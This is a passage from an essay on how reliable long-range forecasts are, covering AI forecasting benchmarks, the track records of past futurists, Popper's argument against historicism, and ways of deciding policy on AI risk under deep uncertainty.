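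The panel also expected greater benefits from rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts of more than a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Experts can expect faster progress to bring both greater benefits and greater danger, so a high estimate of one isn't evidence against the other.

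### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently begun to compete with human experts as a source of forecasts. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on questions based on public data or taken from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and several AI systems. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

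The human results in this comparison are out of date, because superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the institute extrapolates from there. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also questions whether the systems are forecasting or mostly copying market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but an independent analysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), gives its doubts some support. It checked ForecastBench's market questions in August and found that no entrant had clearly beaten the price it was given, and neither had the superforecasters' median.

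Contests with current human opponents also show a small gap. In a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in early 2026, 173 AI systems made forecasts on 297 questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best systems by 1.25 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

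Rankings can make an ordinary model look better than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a system based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Metaculus Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. More specialized systems have done better. An AI from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the same cup, behind two people, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

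The evidence that AI forecasts well is weaker for conditional questions, such as how one party winning an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Long-range forecasts about AI depend heavily on conditional questions, because AI's effects depend on what companies and governments do.

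Questions about cause and effect are harder still. A party might win because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of bad times after its victory wouldn't show that the victory caused them. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which gives them a correct answer to compare with the AI's forecast. The real world is more complicated, but researchers could at least use the game to measure how much accuracy drops from ordinary to conditional to causal questions.

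Both people and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, for instance, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI may therefore be least reliable at forecasting AI progress, which is the subject people most want its help with.

No AI system has a track record of forecasting ten or more years ahead. A new system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard after 50 days, but a ten-year test would end long after developers had replaced the system. Testing current models on old questions is unreliable because their training data may contain the answers. A model trained only on text written before 2000 could forecast events in 2010 or 2020 without having seen the outcomes, but its accuracy might not carry over to models trained on more recent text, or to a period in which technology changes much faster.

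## How long-range forecasts have turned out

AI forecasting systems have no long record yet, but people have been publishing predictions about the year 2000 and later dates for many decades. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to find those predictions and count how many came true, but his main finding was that it is hard to learn much from them.

Some old forecasts were precise enough to check. One from 1972 predicted 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1964 forecast is harder to check. It predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which that happened depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

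The data needed to check even a precise forecast may be missing. One 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser hired to check it found two sources with substantially different figures, and one of the sources counted only people aged 15 and older.

Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline for comparison either, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple extension of the trend. Without one, a forecaster can build up a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above 5 billion. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found that baselines can also be hard to beat.

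Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody seems to have planned to check even the most famous forecasts. The old exercises also weren't experiments, so if one group did better than another, we can't tell whether its method was the cause.

### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, took a more hopeful view. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation that didn't depend on how accurate their predictions were. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and graded hundreds of predictions, nearly all of them about events at least 30 years ahead.

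Asimov and Clarke each got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein got closer to 35%. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. Many of Heinlein's successes were easy, such as predicting that nobody would travel through time. His prediction that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold seemed good at first, but Karnofsky then found another text in which Heinlein said that medicine would conquer it.

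The programmer Dan Luu argued that futurists' record is quite bad overall and that this counts against today's long-range predictions, according to *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022). Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, several of whom had been too vague to grade. Among the rest, he put the accuracy of the business writer Patrick Dixon's predictions at 10%, Ray Kurzweil's at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3%. Luu thinks they did badly because they applied one or two big ideas, such as accelerating growth, to subjects they knew little about.

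Luu had to rely on his memory to find people who had forecast well. One was the engineer Steve Yegge, who was right about half the time when predicting developments in his own field, mostly five to ten years ahead. Luu admits that choosing people this way could introduce bias. If we remember Yegge because he was right, his methods may look better than they are.

Part of the disagreement comes from grading different people, and part comes from the grading rules. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and a middle group that was ambiguous or nearly right. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the middle group, but Luu counts a near miss as a miss. Suppose 30 predictions are right, 30 are wrong, 20 are near misses and 20 are ambiguous. Karnofsky's rule gives

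30 / (30 + 30) = 50%

and Luu's gives

30 / (30 + 30 + 20) = 37.5%

Luu would also throw out any prediction that something "may well" happen, because it can't fail. Arb marked some of these as right.

Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI are worth taking seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's. He expects them to be better, because today's forecasters weigh evidence and state probabilities. Luu replies that stating a probability doesn't help when it rests on a guess. He notes that in Cotra's 2020 model, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes.

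Luu is right that careful presentation can hide a guess. But Karnofsky's conclusion is modest and could hold even if past forecasts were graded much more harshly. Even a 10% chance of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would justify some preparation. His argument is weaker where he applies the success rate of predictions about phones and rockets to a far less ordinary claim.

### Kurzweil's grades

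Grades of the same forecaster's predictions can differ widely, as Kurzweil's case shows. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions about 2009 and 2019, and he graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010).

| Graders | What they graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 89 "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct" |
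| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | About half right |
| 34 volunteers | 105 predictions for 2019 | More than half strongly wrong |
| Luu | 59 predictions for various dates | 4 right |

By Kurzweil's own figures, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, 94% of his predictions were correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong organized two groups of volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions, one for 2009 and one for 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil* explains that each volunteer graded the 2009 predictions in a different random order, so that those who stopped early wouldn't all grade the same ones. The volunteers judged about half of these predictions right, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for ten years ahead. The 2019 predictions did considerably worse, as he reported in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020).

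One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that a sentence of the form "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. "Cars drive themselves" was true of a few cars in 2019 and false of nearly all of them. Kurzweil also divided his text into predictions differently from the volunteers. Suppose a paragraph makes three claims, each with an 80% chance. If a grader scores each sentence, the expected score is 80%. If every part has to be right, and the claims are independent, it is

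0.8³ ≈ 51%

Kurzweil predicted that the economy would still be expanding in 2009, with falling prices spreading from computers to the rest of the economy. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of Forbes examined this prediction and found most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong. US consumer prices did fall slightly that year, so a generous grader could give credit for that part, but they fell during a deep recession, not the expansion he predicted.

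Averaging ratings can also mislead. Karnofsky took the volunteers' results for 2019 to mean that 12% of the predictions were true. Luu objects that 12% was the share of individual ratings that were "true". Only three of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true". If one grader in eight accepts each prediction, about 12% of the ratings are favorable, even though the group as a whole accepts none of the predictions.

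None of this supports Kurzweil's score of 94%, because every outside grader scored him much lower. His mistakes also had a pattern. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. By Luu's figures, the real gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil started with too high a rate and then assumed it would increase.

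### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts grade each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

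About 45% of the forecasts passed, according to Muehlhauser (2017). The best-rated included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The judges disagreed most about vague items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Unlike most futurists of the time, Kahn and Wiener gave some idea of their confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which could mean only that they thought each innovation had a good chance. They also published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept bets at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser concludes from this that they must have given the innovations on the first list probabilities above 83%.

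If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Giving every innovation a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, so the forecasters were badly overconfident. Getting 45 such predictions right might have been impressive if they had expected only half to come true.

The forecasts' accuracy also varied by field. About 80% of those about computers and communication were right, but fewer than about half were in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing that people could already see in 1967. That explanation supports extrapolating from a measured trend, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs. But Albright proposed it after seeing which field had done best, and one successful field out of nine is limited evidence for it.

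### Too much energy, too little food

In the 1970s, many researchers forecast how much energy the United States would use in 2000. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared some of these forecasts with the actual figure, 105 exajoules. Actual use was at the very bottom of the forecast range, and lower than almost any of the forecasters had considered plausible. A scenario by the energy analyst Amory Lovins was an exception.

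Most of them had failed to foresee how much the economy could save by becoming more efficient after the oil shocks of the 1970s. An error of this kind compounds. Suppose a forecaster expects energy use to grow by 3% a year for 25 years, and it grows by 1.5%. The forecast is then too high by

1.03²⁵ / 1.015²⁵ ≈ 1.44

or 44%, even though the yearly difference looks small. The forecasters made it worse by stating ranges that were too narrow.

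Some energy forecasts also had a purpose other than accuracy. The US Atomic Energy Commission published one in 1962 to argue for nuclear power plants, based on past growth in electricity demand and optimistic estimates of nuclear costs. Demand growth later slowed, costs didn't fall as predicted, and orders for new plants had stopped by the 1980s. In 1973 President Nixon announced a plan to end oil imports by 1980, with a graph that Craig and colleagues say was based on little or no analysis. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

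A forecast can also be wrong because people listened to it. If researchers warn of an energy shortage and people respond by insulating their homes, the shortage may never happen. Craig and colleagues cite interviews showing that some of the forecasts influenced policy. But any forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence that people acted because of the warning.

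In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever emergency programs anyone started, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines did kill people in the 1970s, but nowhere near hundreds of millions, and the death rate fell. A later edition changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s", and that forecast failed too. Ehrlich later denied having made any predictions.

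He was right that population would keep growing, and it has more than doubled since 1968. But he wrongly assumed that food production could not keep up. Like the energy forecasters, he underestimated how much people could change what they did, although in his case this led him to predict a catastrophe. Luu looked informally at other pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists.

### Experts' forecasts 25 years later

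Tetlock's questions for political experts avoided many of the problems that Muehlhauser found. The questions had exact wording and a fixed set of possible answers, and the experts gave probabilities. The set of possible answers also provides a baseline. If a country's borders can expand, shrink or stay the same, random guessing is right a third of the time.

Most of the "long-term" results in Tetlock's 2005 book are for forecasts of three to five years, because very few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by then. People often cite the book as showing that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. Accuracy did fall toward chance, but Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had expected from hearing that claim.

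In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some reaching 25 years ahead. Specialists were more accurate than experts from other fields on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with lead time on topics where specialists had shown no advantage at short range.

The nuclear questions were a hard test because only 12% of the countries changed. A forecaster who knew only this base rate and gave it for every country would have had a Brier score of

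0.12 × (1 − 0.12)² + 0.88 × 0.12² ≈ 0.11

which looks excellent but requires no idea of *which* countries would change. Specialists could add value only by telling those countries from the rest. Their success is among the best evidence that anyone can forecast decades ahead, though building a bomb takes years and leaves signs that experts can follow. A sudden technical breakthrough may give much less warning.

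### Forecasts of AI that came out too low

Recent AI forecasts mostly have short lead times, but they are precise enough to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Some of his examples are:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
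| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
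| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027*, which mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be bringing in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact bringing in around $65 billion.

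One of the two reasons Todd gives for his errors is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. In January 2026, Cotra made a similar choice when she forecast METR's time horizon. The longer trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this only to 24 hours.

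He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Test scores tend to follow an S-curve, in which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects each step to add the same two points will therefore forecast a rise from 10% to 12% when they should forecast a rise to 20%.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The survey's forecast for RE-Bench was also about right. Its largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

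Some of the errors were in the other direction. Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Naam calculates that the 80%-reliability horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. AI may therefore be ahead of forecasts on tests and behind some of them in ordinary work. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

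### The Millennium Prize problems

Forecasters did especially badly on mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Several groups had estimated when AI would solve such a problem:

| Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 |
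| LEAP's experts | 20% by 2030 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |
| Superforecasters, summer 2026 | 5% during 2026 |

In September 2026, AI produced an apparent solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to Todd, formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

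The researchers' median was about 28 years too late, but this doesn't mean they had ruled out an early solution. If someone expects an even chance within 30 years, and the yearly chance stays constant, the chance within the first 21 months is

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) ≈ 4%

The superforecasters made their estimate only months before these results, when much more evidence was available, and still gave 5%. That is close to the historical base rate of 4% a year, since people had solved one of the problems in about 25 years. Whether or not the superforecasters relied on that rate, the comparison shows how the outside view can fail. The rate was based on the work of human mathematicians, who by 2026 were no longer the only ones working on the problems.

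Todd had considered the inside view, and his forecast was also far off. He didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so soon, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That was a reasonable doubt in 2025, when few results could settle it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

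An event given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20, so this result alone doesn't prove that superforecasters are badly calibrated. It is more worrying because, as Alexander points out, they have underestimated AI progress every year. He also reports that some experts see no problem with the way they forecast.

### Which forecasts get counted

These misses are weaker evidence against the experts than their number suggests, because many had the same cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress will be very fast, in which case 20 different milestones will all arrive early. The forecaster correctly gives each milestone a 10% chance of arriving early. If all 20 do, the forecaster has been surprised by one event that had a 10% chance, rather than by 20 independent ones. Likewise, two results on Millennium Prize problems in the same autumn count as much less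 than two independent failures. Underestimating progress again each year is stronger evidence against forecasters, because they had time to learn from the previous miss.

People also tend to remember the successes. Suppose an optimist gave a 50% chance of a mathematical breakthrough in 2026 and a skeptic gave 5%. The breakthrough favors the optimist by 10 to 1. But if the optimist had also given 50% in 2024 and 2025, and the skeptic 5%, the two quiet years count against the optimist. The combined likelihood ratio is

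10 × (0.5 / 0.95)² ≈ 2.8

Company leaders have commercial reasons to say that great things are coming soon, and a leader who says this every year will be right in the year it happens. Schmidt deserves credit for his forecast, but a fair test of his judgment would include all his other forecasts.

Even forecasts of famous events can be hard to grade. In 1949, Heinlein wrote that space travel would come well within fifty years. Arb marked this as wrong, but readers of Karnofsky questioned the grade because people reached orbit in 1961 and the Moon in 1969. The forecast is wrong only if Heinlein meant travel for ordinary passengers.

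The present record of long-range AI forecasts makes underestimates of progress look more common than they may turn out to be, because the forecasts with distant dates that can be scored early are mostly those that were too slow. If someone predicts a breakthrough for 2054 and it comes in 2026, we know at once that the date was too late, but if someone predicts one for 2040 and it won't come until 2070, we have to wait until 2040 to find out that the date was too early.

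### Errors in both directions

Kurzweil and Ehrlich expected too much change too soon, while recent forecasters of AI expected too little. *Futurism's Track Record* offers an explanation based on its author's impressions from reading many old predictions, rather than on a systematic count. It argues that educated common sense almost always underestimates what technology will eventually be able to do, that futurists judge feasibility better but often expect advances too early, and that neither group can foresee the social effects. This fits Kurzweil well, but AI's recent progress in mathematics came sooner than most specialists expected, so forecasts are not always too early.

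Because long-range forecasts have been wrong in both directions, widening the range is a better correction than shifting every date the same way. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects some capability in 2040, and similar forecasts have often been wrong about the wait by a factor of two in either direction. The 14-year wait becomes a range of 7 to 28 years, or 2033 to 2054. The forecast is still useful for planning, since it puts much of the probability within a working lifetime, but it can't justify confidence in any single year.

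The right correction also depends on what someone is predicting. Forecasts of measured quantities with steady trends, such as those Kahn and Wiener made about computers, have the best record. Forecasts of how people will use a technology or respond to a threat have a much weaker one. Musk's prediction of abundance within ten years combines both kinds. He may underestimate what AI will be able to do by 2036 and still expect money to become meaningless far too soon.

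## Whether the far future can be forecast at all

A wider range is an improvement only if the future contains the kinds of events the forecaster had in mind. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can count on this, because new knowledge keeps changing what people can do. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicism", his name for the view that social science should find the laws or trends of history and use them to predict its course, with Marxism as his main example.

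McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, follows Popper's own summary of the argument, which has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can make predictions as physics does.
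5. Therefore historicism fails.

Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes him as saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He also offered a formal proof, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes its conclusion that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. Roughly, if a machine worked out today what it would discover tomorrow, it would already have made the discovery.

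McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know how much farming would improve. Marx had a further problem, because publishing his forecast added to the knowledge on which the outcome depended. Factory owners could learn from his books how capitalism might collapse and change their practices to prevent it.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a similar argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub. By describing the wheel, the forecaster has already invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, since stating the prediction requires the concept.

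### Predicting a result without its method

Describing the wheel is most of the work of inventing it, but this is not true of many other discoveries. For example, anyone in 2024 could have predicted that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. The forecast would have been precise because mathematicians already knew the exact statement of the hypothesis, even though nobody could have described the proof. Mises Wire discusses a related reply to Popper, that people may know roughly what lies ahead without knowing the details.

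Someone can forecast that METR's task time horizon will reach 2,000 hours by 2028 without knowing which training methods will produce that result, just as Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of solar panels without knowing how engineers would make them cheaper. MacIntyre himself accepted that statistical regularities allow some prediction even when nobody understands their causes.

Popper's argument still limits such forecasts. In a passage the website Farnam Street quotes, he accepts that some trends can be explained, but says they last only as long as the conditions behind them. AI progress depends partly on a supply of new ideas, and nobody can inspect next year's ideas to check that there will be enough, so a forecaster can only ask how often similar trends have continued.

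The argument also applies more strongly to forecasts of welfare than to forecasts of capability. One can forecast a date for the 2,000-hour horizon without listing future discoveries, but a forecast of what people will be able to buy in 2036, or of whether safety researchers will have learned to control AI, depends much more on what those discoveries are. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the singularity between what Popper calls "technological prediction", a forecast of what would follow if people took certain steps, and "prophecy", a forecast of what will happen whatever they do.

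Anders Sandberg, who studies humanity's long-term future, replied to Popper in a talk, *Popper vs macrohistory* (Sandberg, 2021). Summarizing it in *A somewhat delayed annual review*, he says that some of Popper's objections demand too much precision or determinism, and that forecasters can avoid them by using probabilities. Someone who gives a breakthrough a 30% chance, for example, doesn't claim to know tomorrow's knowledge today. But Sandberg thinks Popper's central point about knowledge stands and is a major restriction. It applies even to astronomy, because a prediction about the distant future of stars and galaxies has to allow for what intelligent life might do to them. He adds that history would probably go differently if we could rerun it, so even a perfect record of the past is a single sample.

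Climate change is a harder case for Popper's followers. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people rightly plan around climate forecasts for 2100, even though these also depend on future technology and politics. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* replies that climate forecasts use physical laws, which hold everywhere, while AI forecasts use trends that can stop.

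Climate scientists can use physics to calculate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. They can't use it to predict how much people will emit, so they calculate the warming for several emission paths. Popper allowed conditional predictions of this kind. AI forecasters can make them too, but they have no law that connects computing power to what an AI will do.

The same essay calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction. Popper's argument can't support that, because if the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, nobody can rule out that it will lead to AGI by then.

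### Can a probability of extinction guide policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to companies using such forecasts. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification. They consider three ways to justify a probability: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and a forecaster's own judgment.

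Induction works for car insurance because an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI using comparisons with extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which makes this an extreme form of the reference class problem.

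Deduction can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to destroy farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Estimates based on the brain's computing power rest on much weaker assumptions, and they don't cover loss of control.

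Long-range forecasts of AI must therefore rely on judgment, and the judgments vary enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave at most 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

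They also argue that a good track record can't show whose estimate to trust. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster greatly overstates the chance of very rare events. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion questions to reliably identify the better forecaster by Brier score.

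This overstates the difficulty, because most of those questions aren't about rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so a few hundred questions about rare events can expose a large exaggeration. But they would have to be questions about other subjects, such as bank failures or earthquakes, and someone who is good at those may still be bad at judging AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether skill carries over is therefore stronger than their statistical argument.

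### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to use any probability still has to decide what to do. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. Comparing only expected costs, the rule is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it is above

$10 billion / (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 0.02%

If a government accepts these figures but rejects the rule because the risk is "too uncertain", it is acting as if the chance were below 0.02%.

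The same calculation shows when disagreement about the risk matters. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%. Both are far above the 0.02% threshold, so the two groups could agree on this rule. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2%, between the two medians, and they would disagree.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the rule might not halve the risk. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase it. If they are right, no probability of catastrophe would justify the restrictions. One reader of their essay asked how they can be confident about what restrictions would do if forecasts about AI are so unreliable.

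Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. Scientists can calculate what would happen if nobody acted to stop an asteroid, but there is no clear equivalent for AI, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting company Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy, including for unique events. According to a summary of the post, probabilities make forecasters accountable by showing who is consistently accurate about AI progress, and they work well alongside scenarios. That is a good reason to forecast milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It is a weaker reason to forecast extinction, since nobody would be left to check the forecast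 if it came true.

### Deep uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Researchers who study deep uncertainty have developed methods for finding such policies. Uncertainty is deep when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how probable its outcomes are. No single probability distribution is then defensible, unlike with a roulette wheel, whose odds are known.

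One response is to use a range of probabilities. If a policy is the best choice at every probability from 0.4% to 12%, nobody needs to settle on a single number. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but also prefers to show a whole distribution because averages can mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A distribution shows how much people might learn from further research, but if they have to decide now and care only about the expected loss, they still need the average.

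The philosopher Gregor Betz suggested sorting possibilities into three groups instead of assigning them probabilities. Some are known to be consistent with established science. Others contradict it, so planners can drop them. Nobody has shown whether the rest are consistent with it or not. Hopster similarly argues that studies of the future should map a range of possibilities instead of predicting one.

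Betz's middle group would include both desktop factories that build almost anything and an AI that takes over the world. Classifying them this way treats hopeful and frightening claims alike, and it keeps people from mistaking "not ruled out" for "likely". But the group is too large for a government to prepare for everything in it.

### A choice among three policies

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), starts with candidate policies. Analysts use a computer to test each policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then try to improve the policy and test it again. The goal is a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

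A small invented example shows how this can change a decision. A government can let companies develop AI at full speed, require them to pass safety tests at each stage, or halt development. The scores show how good each result would be:

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Expected score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 60 | 100 | −200 | 74 | 240 |
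| Staged tests | 55 | 80 | 20 | 66.3 | 20 |
| Halt | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30.4 | 80 |

The government's best guess is a 50% chance of slow progress, 48% of fast and safe progress, and 2% of fast and dangerous progress. Full speed has the highest expected score under these probabilities. A policy's regret is how far its score falls short of the best policy's score in the same future. If progress is fast and dangerous, full speed scores −200 and a halt scores 40, so full speed has a regret of 240. Staged tests are the robust choice because their regret is never more than 20.

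If the other two futures keep the same odds relative to each other, staged tests also have the higher expected score once the chance of danger exceeds 5.3%. A government that is sure the chance is near 2% should choose full speed, but one that can't defend any one number between 0.4% and 12% has good reason to give up a few points for protection against disaster.

The method still requires judgment because someone has to choose the futures. Suppose an official adds a fourth, in which a hostile rival overtakes any country that slows down. Full speed scores 50 there, and the other two policies score −200. The largest regret is now 250 for both staged tests and a halt, but 240 for full speed, so full speed becomes the robust choice. The official didn't have to say how likely the fourth future was. But leaving it out would also have been a judgment, so analysts still need at least a rough idea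 of which futures are too improbable to include. They could also look for a better policy, such as staged tests that the government speeds up if a rival gets close.

### When a better long-range forecast is worth having

Policies that people can revise reduce the need for distant forecasts. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, studied how much in an economic model. A decision-maker chooses a level of some activity *X* in every period, while the ideal level *θ* keeps changing. The loss in each period is

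½(*X* − *θ*)² + ½*α*(change in *X*)²

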